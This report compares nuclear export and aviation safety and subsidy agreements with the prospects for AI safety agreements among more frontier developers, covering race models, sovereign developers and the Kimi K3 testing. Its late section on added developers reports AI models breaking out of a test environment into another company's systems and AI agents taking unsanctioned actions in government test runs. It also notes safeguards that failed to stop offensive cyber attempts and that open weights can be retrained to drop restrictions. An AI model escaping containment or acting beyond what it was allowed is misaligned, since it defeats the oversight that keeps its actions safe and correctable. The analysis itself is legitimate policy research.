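South Korea gave up its French plant in January 1976, before the guidelines existed. Park Chung-hee's government had a secret weapons program, and American officials warned that the plant would endanger the military alliance and the loans for South Korea's next reactor.

Pakistan depended less on Washington and resisted its pressure to give up a reprocessing plant it was buying from France. France announced in December 1976 that it would sign no new contracts for such plants, but it kept its contract with Pakistan until 1978, when Pakistan refused a redesign that would have prevented the plant from producing pure plutonium. By then the French contractor, SGN, had handed over most of the plans. West Germany stopped approving new reprocessing exports in 1977 but went ahead with its existing deal with Brazil.

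Only one of the eight reactors Brazil ordered has entered service, in 2001, and the German enrichment process never worked on an industrial scale. The Brazilian navy instead developed centrifuges in secret, outside international inspection.

Sarkar (2018), in *Whack-A-Mole*, concludes that American efforts to curb West European nuclear exports between 1974 and 1978 only partly succeeded. The South Korean case suggests that pressure on a dependent buyer could work faster than guidelines agreed among sellers. The guidelines mattered more for later sales, and neither France nor West Germany announced another sale of a reprocessing plant to a developing country.

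### How the nuclear rules held

The guidelines had no legal force, and the group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed. Exporters kept competing on the conditions the guidelines left open. In 1979 Argentina chose a German reactor over a cheaper Canadian one because Canada insisted on full-scope safeguards.

Pakistan turned from plutonium to enriched uranium. The engineer A. Q. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistani buyers ordered the parts piecemeal from European firms. A plutonium reprocessing plant is large and takes years to build, usually under a contract between governments, so exporters could see whether their rivals were selling one. They were much worse at noticing orders for pumps and valves. Pakistan tested its first bombs in 1998.

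The Nuclear Suppliers Group became active again only after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered how much equipment Iraq had bought in Europe for a secret bomb program. In 1992 its members made full-scope safeguards a condition for exporting reactors and fuel, and added controls on equipment with both civilian and military uses.

Before China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it had agreed to build a reactor in Pakistan, which refuses full-scope safeguards. After joining, it built more reactors there, arguing that the earlier agreement covered them. The older members also made an exception for a large market. In 2008, at Washington's request, they exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, from the safeguards requirement. American, French and Russian reactor makers all hoped for Indian orders.

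The group now has 48 members, according to Unbound Medicine's *Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*. They include Brazil and South Korea, two of the customers from the 1970s. Admitting new exporters has brought most potential sellers under the same rules, but a larger group finds it harder to tighten those rules because members decide by consensus.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than American officials feared in the 1960s. The group helped, but so did the treaty, American security guarantees and the difficulty of building a bomb, and nobody can separate their effects.

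### Joint certification of European aircraft

An airliner cannot carry passengers until a government authority has certified its design. In the 1960s each European country certified designs separately, so the makers of Concorde had to deal with two sets of officials. Frustration with this duplication led to the creation of the Joint Aviation Authorities in 1970, according to the aviation journalist David Learmount. Airbus's partners founded their consortium the same year. The new aviation body began with common standards for airworthiness and maintenance and later took on flight operations and licensing.

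The rules of Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities were not binding, and each country still issued its own certificates. The EU therefore created a single regulator, now called the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose certificates are valid throughout the bloc. It began work in 2003 and had issued more than 20,000 certificates by the end of 2005, according to EASA's *20 years of safe aviation* (2023).

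Governments rarely give up a national power willingly, but European governments did so when they adopted common aircraft certification. This made jointly built aircraft cheaper to sell, so it helped Airbus, Europe's champion, as well as passengers. Nuclear exporters had no such incentive to follow shared export guidelines, because each could lose an order by doing so.

### The 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both cases, software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

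China's regulator grounded the 737 MAX on March 11. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft and delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, maintained that it was airworthy. EASA grounded it on March 12, and the FAA followed on March 13, citing satellite data and evidence from the wreckage that linked the two crashes.

A regulator has reasons to hesitate before grounding its own country's best-selling airliner, especially if it approved the design. Chinese and European regulators had less reason to hesitate over the Boeing 737 MAX, and they may have had a motive to ground it, because Boeing competes with Airbus and with the Chinese state manufacturer COMAC. European airlines could fly the MAX again from January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume flights until January 2023, during a long trade dispute with the United States, and outsiders cannot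 tell how much of that delay was due to caution.

The dates of the MAX groundings make the case for a second producer look stronger than it is. Singapore and Australia, which make no airliners, suspended MAX flights on March 12, a few hours before EASA. Any country can close its airspace to an aircraft, but judging when a redesigned one is safe takes engineers who know airliners in detail. When the FAA evaluated new pilot training for the MAX, the foreign regulators who took part came from the EU, Canada and Brazil, all of which have aircraft manufacturers. EASA also reviewed the design itself, approved the aircraft ten weeks after the FAA did, and temporarily barred pilots from using the autopilot in certain precision landings.

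This independent check had already failed once. EASA accepted the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 based largely on the FAA's work, since the two agencies rely on each other's findings to avoid duplication. That saves manufacturers money, but it meant that EASA's engineers looked closely at the faulty software only after 346 people had died.

### The 1992 limits on aircraft subsidies

Governments have had much more trouble agreeing on subsidies than on safety. A 1979 agreement removed trade barriers in civil aircraft but did not limit subsidies, according to FlightGlobal, a trade magazine. Ten years later the United States complained about a German scheme that protected Airbus from exchange-rate losses. It brought the case under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization (WTO), and won.

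The European side blocked the ruling, as the rules then allowed, but Germany withdrew the scheme anyway, according to the US trade representative's announcement *U.S. Files WTO Case Against EU Over Unfair Airbus Subsidies*. Washington dropped a second, broader case in July 1992, when the two sides reached a deal.

The 1992 treaty, published as *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America*, banned new production subsidies. It limited launch aid and other direct support to 33 percent of an aircraft's development cost and required the manufacturer to repay that support within 17 years. The interest rate on support covering the first 25 percent of that cost had to be at least the government's borrowing rate, and the rate on the other 8 percent had to be at least one percentage point higher.

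Suppose an aircraft costs $10 billion to develop and governments advance $3.3 billion. They forecast 500 sales and plan for repayments of $5 billion, including interest. Under the treaty, the manufacturer must repay 20 percent of that, or $1 billion, by the 200th delivery and 70 percent, or $3.5 billion, by the 425th. If sales stop at 425, the governments recover their money with only $200 million in interest. If sales stop at 200, they lose $2.3 billion. The treaty therefore made launch aid less generous but left taxpayers with much of the risk.

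American manufacturers benefited from research that NASA and the Pentagon paid for. Europe objected to this as much as Washington objected to launch aid, according to Airbus' *EU US Agreement on Large Civil Aircraft 1992* (2021). The treaty limited the yearly benefit from such indirect support to 3 percent of the civil aircraft industry's sales, or 4 percent of any one firm's. To apply that limit, somebody had to estimate how much a government research project had saved Boeing. European Voice reported that European officials complained that Washington declared no indirect aid.

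FlightGlobal blames the treaty's failure on this vague definition and on the lack of enforcement. A government that suspected a violation could ask for consultations and, if those failed, leave the treaty. The two sides had also planned to bring in countries such as Canada, Japan and Russia, but never did.

The treaty lasted 12 years, partly because Boeing tolerated it. When American officials considered a WTO case over the A380 in 1999 and 2000, Boeing did not support one. Airbus had about 30 percent of the market in 1990 and more than half by 2004, and European governments had committed $3.2 billion in launch aid to the A380. On October 6, 2004, the United States filed a WTO case and ended the treaty. The European Commission filed a case over aid to Boeing. It also argued that Washington owed it a year's notice, according to the US Office of Trade Agreements Negotiations and Compliance.

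### The WTO cases and the truce

The United States and the EU each won a WTO case over the other's aircraft subsidies. In 2019 arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $7.5 billion of European trade a year, and in 2020 they allowed the EU to retaliate against $4 billion of American trade, according to WITA, a Washington trade association. Some of the tariffs fell on wine, cheese and tractors, whose makers had nothing to do with aircraft. The first award came 15 years after the complaint, in the year Airbus announced the end of A380 production, so the rulings were far too late to influence the subsidy decisions in dispute.

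In June 2021 the two sides suspended their tariffs for five years. Under the framework that USTR (2021) announced, each side "intends" to finance its manufacturer on market terms and to fund research through an open process. The framework contains no numerical limits. The two sides also agreed to respond together to state support in countries such as China, and having a shared rival gave them a reason to stop fighting each other.

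In July 2026, the EU extended its suspension of tariffs in the Airbus-Boeing dispute because the United States had not reimposed its own, according to MLex's *EU Commission prolongs pause on tariffs in Airbus-Boeing dispute* (2026). Washington made no formal announcement at first, but people familiar with the matter said both governments had effectively dropped the dispute, according to Air Freight News' *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus*.

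A new dispute had already begun over a €3 billion ($3.4 billion) loan package for Airbus, which the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, announced on June 29. It was the bank's largest corporate loan ever. Euronews' *Airbus loan shows Europe reclaiming strategic autonomy, EIB chief says* (2026) reports that the bank's president presented it as a sign that Europe was reclaiming its strategic autonomy. Boeing asked the US government to demand the loan's terms. Rogelberg's *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (2026) reports that in October the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his office still had no details and the loan might violate the truce.

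The EU replied that the loan supports general research, including on defense, and is not launch aid for a particular aircraft, according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026). Neither side had reimposed tariffs by late October.

The subsidy in dispute may be small. If a commercial bank would have charged one percentage point more, the loan saves Airbus €30 million a year. If the truce collapsed, tariffs would return on $11.5 billion of goods. But outsiders cannot judge whether Airbus is paying a market rate without seeing the loan's interest rate. The 1992 treaty required governments to disclose the size of their support, the planned repayment period and the expected return, but it might not have covered a loan that Airbus can spend on many projects.

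### Why safety was easier to settle than money

Seven governments began the talks that led to the nuclear export guidelines, which are still in place. Only two negotiated the aircraft subsidy treaty, which is no longer in force. Having few producers helps an agreement last, but it cannot be the main explanation. Being able to see what a rival is doing cannot be the main explanation either, since launch aid for aircraft was at least as visible as a nuclear reprocessing contract.

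The parties to each set of safety talks shared a fear. No nuclear exporter wanted another test like India's, and an airliner crash can frighten passengers away from every manufacturer. A subsidy, by contrast, mostly hurts the other side. Limits on subsidies also affect rivals unequally, because a newcomer needs the aid more than an established leader does. In 1992 Boeing could accept a rule that let governments fund up to a third of Airbus's development costs. By 2004 Airbus was the larger seller, and Washington saw the same rule as permission to keep subsidizing the market leader.

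Leaving any of the safety agreements also carried a penalty. West Germany and South Korea relied on American troops, and a manufacturer that ignored EASA could not sell to European airlines. These conditions were unusually favorable because most of the governments were allies, yet West Germany still kept its contract with Brazil.

The aviation rules have held better than the nuclear ones, probably because firms gain commercially from complying. A certified firm can sell in more markets, whereas an exporter that refuses to sell a fuel plant may just lose the order. A safety rule that required AI developers to delay a profitable model would be more like the nuclear rules.

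## What more frontier developers would mean for AI safety agreements

A developer that delays a profitable AI model loses sales and may let a rival get ahead. Researchers have built simple models of how developers weigh the drawbacks of delay against the risk of an accident, and these give a first idea of whether an extra competitor makes an accident more likely. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

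### The race model

In this model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

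A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team values that at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level s by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so its expected gain is d × s × e/µ. But it already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and the added risk of disaster in that case lowers its expected payoff by d/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

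With µ and e both at 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three, 75 percent for four and 80 percent for five. Each new team adds less risk than the one before. Enmity (e) matters at least as much as the number of teams. Lowering e to 0.5 cuts the risk with four teams from 75 to 50 percent. A French or Canadian champion might mind losing to an American company less than a Chinese champion would, so it would probably add less risk than in these calculations.

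Extra teams can also lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. A larger field is more likely to include a strong team, which then wins. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent if µ is 1, but cuts it from 3 to about 1 percent if µ is 5.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the winner's safety level depends only on its lead over the runner-up. Adding teams raises the risk because the top two are likely to be closer together. But a newcomer that everyone knows is far behind would not change that lead. The most likely result of the budgets governments have approved so far is a subsidized developer of this kind, which by this reasoning would do little harm.

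Nobody has measured e or µ for AI. The model also treats the race as a single event, so the teams can't watch one another and agree to slow down.

### What rivals know, and whether losers matter

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes the model so that a higher score improves a state's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee victory. In this version, accurate information about rivals makes two states compete less if it shows they are far apart, but makes them cut back sharply on safety if it shows they are close. Public information is usually safer, except where a tiny lead decides the race.

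During the missile race of the 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and Washington responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A government that exaggerates its AI champion's progress to impress voters could cause similar alarm, as Japan's announcement of the Fifth Generation project did.

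Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's work can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. Both states then take less care, because each bears the burden of its own precautions while its safety depends partly on the other's. In the version where neither knows its capability, two complete enemies with equal influence on the outcome choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's choice mattered.

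The danger from a national champion that trails the frontier depends on the type of risk. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that only the most advanced developer creates risk, so a follower adds risk only if it pushes the leader to go faster. That assumption is reasonable for an AI system that escapes human control because it is more capable than any before it. It is less reasonable for cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, because people could still misuse a model some months behind the frontier to cause serious harm.

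Evidence on how followers behave is limited. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, suggests that a laggard will not use a risky technology before catching up if it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) instead links falling behind to unsafe development. A government that has promised its voters a frontier model may behave more like the people in the experiment than the states in the model.

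### The case against more developers

Developers that would all prefer to slow down may still need a rule that binds everyone. At Davos in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both indicated they would favor slowing down if all their competitors did. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the problem: each laboratory gains customers by arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. With three equal laboratories, each takes into account only a third of the danger it creates. A fourth would reduce that share to a quarter and give every laboratory less reason to be careful.

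In Gan's main example, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A common rule on how much computing power goes to research would lengthen this to 69 months. If only one laboratory slows, the others slow only part of the way. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from another group's scenario, so these figures illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts.

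Six American companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its compute on safety only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under the common rule on speed.

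All six signatories answer to the same government. Even a foreign champion well behind the leaders would bring another government into the talks. Because training methods keep getting more efficient, a follower that starts with an eighth of the leader's compute and doubles it every year could match today's best model in about 14 months. The leaders could safely pause for six months without this follower, but a slowdown like Gan's, which adds more than four years, would need to include it to be safe.

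Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt a firm just as much if it stayed out, so each firm may as well try to win. State sponsors would add money to the pool, but advanced chips are scarce, so in the short run a national champion would take some of its resources from its rivals.

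Each new developer is also another place where a test could go wrong or someone could steal a model. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute this to poor isolation and a decision to reduce the safeguards, not to any intention by the models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in ten of its own test runs. If such experienced organizations make these mistakes, a new national laboratory working to a political deadline probably would too.

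National prestige could make a champion harder to restrain than a private company. Ministers who have spent billions on a domestic model would have to explain to voters why its development should stop, which Concorde's sponsors never managed to do for their project. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) expect that an arms race may follow once governments judge their AI against an adversary's, with each side also trying to damage the other's data centers and supplies. Their model is a diagram of possible causes that they have not tested against data.

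Some researchers are more hopeful about rival states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead governments to choose a full pause over a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A pause is more likely if winning brings only a modest advantage. If governments think the winner will dominate everyone else, they will accept a much higher risk.

### The case for more developers

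*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organization Forethought, considers whether Western countries should merge their leading projects into one. One danger is that a merger would concentrate power. A single project would have no rival with the expertise to expose misconduct, and little commercial reason to share its best systems with the rest of the world. It would also work so closely with the US government that a small group might find it easier to seize power. Forethought concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging would probably do more harm than good. *AI centralization and the One Ring* similarly argues that having several projects could remove much of the concern about concentrated power.

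Dispersing power is a weaker argument for adding national champions, because the United States already has between three and five frontier developers. But all of them are subject to the same government, as the directive of June 2026 showed. Only two governments, the United States and China, control frontier AI, and a third would disperse power considerably. A champion that changed the balance of power this way would also make the race more dangerous. In the race model with µ and e at 1, a third government raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent, while a sixth company raises it only from 80 to 83 percent.

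Competitors can also improve safety. Forethought notes that they have reasons to examine one another's systems, publish safety research and build products that customers trust. A state with its own developer might also be better at judging foreign models, as Europe's aircraft regulator was at judging the redesigned 737 MAX. But testing a model takes far fewer people and chips than training one. Britain has a respected testing institute but no frontier developer, so a government that mainly wants independent checks could get them for much less than building a developer would cost.

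Another argument is that countries without a developer have no say. In the interview with Reed, Leicht predicts that most countries will by default bear the risks of AI while getting few of its benefits. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) found that Europe knows little about progress at the frontier and that its main sources of leverage give it limited influence. A domestic developer would help with both, since its staff would understand the technology and other governments would want its cooperation.

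A place in AI negotiations helps safety only if the state uses it for that purpose. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, reports that debates about sovereignty in middle powers rarely concern large shared dangers. Foreign governments reacted to the June directive mainly by worrying about an American "kill switch", although the directive was issued because of a dangerous capability. The memo suggests that Washington could offer reliable access to frontier models in return for safety commitments. A state with a successful national champion would find that offer less attractive.

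The clearest theoretical support for a state-backed developer comes from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that "cautious public entry" can help in some circumstances. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a public project that put safety first could encourage private companies to be more careful, and says Switzerland is advancing a similar model. Switzerland's Apertus is open about its data and methods, but it is too far behind to influence the leading companies. A project large enough to influence them would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and its sponsors would probably want it to move fast.

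### What sovereign developers have done

Sovereign developers have promised roughly as much as the American companies. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks stating which risks would lead them to hold back a model. Seven were from outside the United States: Mistral, Cohere, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, the UAE's G42 and Technology Innovation Institute, and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Naver, G42 and Cohere had published frameworks by the February 2025 deadline, but Mistral had not.

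The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha were among its first signatories, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer was on the first list. The smaller companies took on fewer obligations by signing, because the safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Schwab and colleagues estimate that Mistral and Cohere are still below the compute threshold in California's law on frontier developers.

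When safety rules threatened to raise the champions' costs, their governments opposed the rules. In November 2023, during the last stage of negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the large models that other AI products are built on. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had lobbied against such rules. The Act included them anyway, with lighter duties for most open models. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive joined other business leaders in asking the EU to delay parts of the Act for two years, and about a week later the company said it would sign the Act's code of practice. France might have opposed the rules without Mistral, but the 2023 negotiations are the best evidence so far that a champion can change its host's position on safety.

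Few other governments have tested their willingness to regulate AI developers. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found that only 22 percent of their provisions on general-purpose AI are legally binding. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions requires developers to have their models evaluated. Nearly all the official testing bodies lack the power to act on what they find. Sponsors could instead make outside testing a condition of their financial support. South Korea's August 2026 contest had no separate score for safety, though the expert judges may have considered it.

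### The Kimi K3 assessment

Testers can examine an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation. UK AISI has tested several Chinese ones, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and published those results in July 2026. That month it also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so the testers had to use a hosted version and could run only some of their usual tests.

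The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations when the testers asked. Kimi K3 did better at these tasks than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results do not show whether those would have prevented such attempts.

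Even good safeguards would be less effective on an open-weight model. Users who download the weights can retrain the model to ignore its restrictions, and the developer cannot recall their copies. After the June directive, Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 before restoring it, because customers reached the model only through Anthropic's servers. Many sovereign developers publish their weights so that their citizens can keep using a model whatever happens abroad, but this also means the developers cannot withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

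Gan's model is more favorable to openness. If every laboratory published its research findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. But a champion that published while the leaders kept their methods secret would not have this effect. Publishing weights also reveals less than publishing methods, and Gan acknowledges that in practice releases come late and help foreign rivals.

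### What governments have signed

States with their own AI programs have joined safety statements about as readily as others. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of potentially catastrophic harm from frontier AI. The signatories included the United States, China, France, India, South Korea, the UAE and Switzerland. At the 2025 Paris summit, the United States and Britain declined to sign a vaguer statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that France, China and India accepted. These statements are not binding, so signing one is little evidence of whether a government would restrain its own developer.

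Membership of the international network of AI safety institutes is more informative, because members share technical work. The ten founding members in November 2024 were the United States, Britain, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya. Several fund domestic developers. India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia also have ambitious programs but were not members. A country's ties to Washington explain this pattern better than whether it has a national champion. The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI reported that it met in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss best practice in testing.

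China has started a separate channel for international cooperation on AI. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping promised in July 2026 to cooperate with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. If sovereign developers split between this organization and the American-led network, a common rule would need agreement between the two groups as well as within them.

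### Separate projects and one pooled project

If middle powers pooled their efforts in one project, a safety agreement would have fewer parties. If five middle powers each had a frontier developer, a pause would need the agreement of seven governments, including the United States and China, and 21 pairs of governments might want to check on each other. With one joint project, there would be three parties and three pairs.

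The number of developers matters less if they can all see what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh show that when two rivals observe each other perfectly, they stop at or before a definite point, because each knows the other will see it stop and follow. Their argument extends to any number of firms. But if news of a rival's decision arrives slowly, both may keep racing until disaster strikes. A developer also has less reason to stop if it suspects that a rival never will. If each rival independently has a 5 percent chance of being one that never stops, the chance of facing at least one is about 10 percent with two rivals and 26 percent with six.

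*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that verification would make cooperation more likely, and that strong enough penalties would give careful developers an advantage over reckless ones. A project on the scale of Leicht's plan would be fairly easy to find, because it would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of electricity and millions of chips from a few suppliers. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were being used for. With five smaller projects, they would have more sites to inspect and would have to deal with five sets of officials, each with their own secrets to protect.

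A pooled project would also have some inspection built in, because engineers and officials from each member country would work inside it and no member could easily use it for a secret program. That would reassure the members more than it would reassure China, which might see the project as an extension of the American side. Having more insiders would also increase the risk of the weights leaking. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a US-led allied project would be less secure than a national one but more secure than a corporate one. It also predicts that a national project would face more pressure to move fast than an allied project with a clear lead.

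A project that is easy to inspect may still be hard to pause. Britain and France each wanted to leave Concorde several times, but never at the same time. A pooled AI project could have the same problem, depending on its voting rule. Suppose each of five members has an independent 20 percent chance of wanting a halt in a given year. The chance of a halt that year is 0.03 percent if it needs unanimity, about 6 percent if it needs a majority, and 67 percent if any single member can order one. The last rule would be the safest, but few governments would put $100 billion into a project that one partner could stop. A compromise would let any member order a short pause while independent testers examine the model, but require a majority to extend it.

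Some proposals would go further and put all frontier development into one global project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) explains that such a project could devote more effort to safety because it would have no competitors, and that its members could restrict it as needed. But it would need cooperation that may be unprecedented, and it could become much more powerful than any single member, which is the danger that worries Forethought.

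A pooled middle-power project would add fewer parties to an agreement than five separate projects, but it is also much more likely to reach the frontier. Five projects behind the frontier would complicate a long pause without speeding up the leaders much. A successful joint project would be easier to negotiate with, but the leaders would race harder against a serious competitor.
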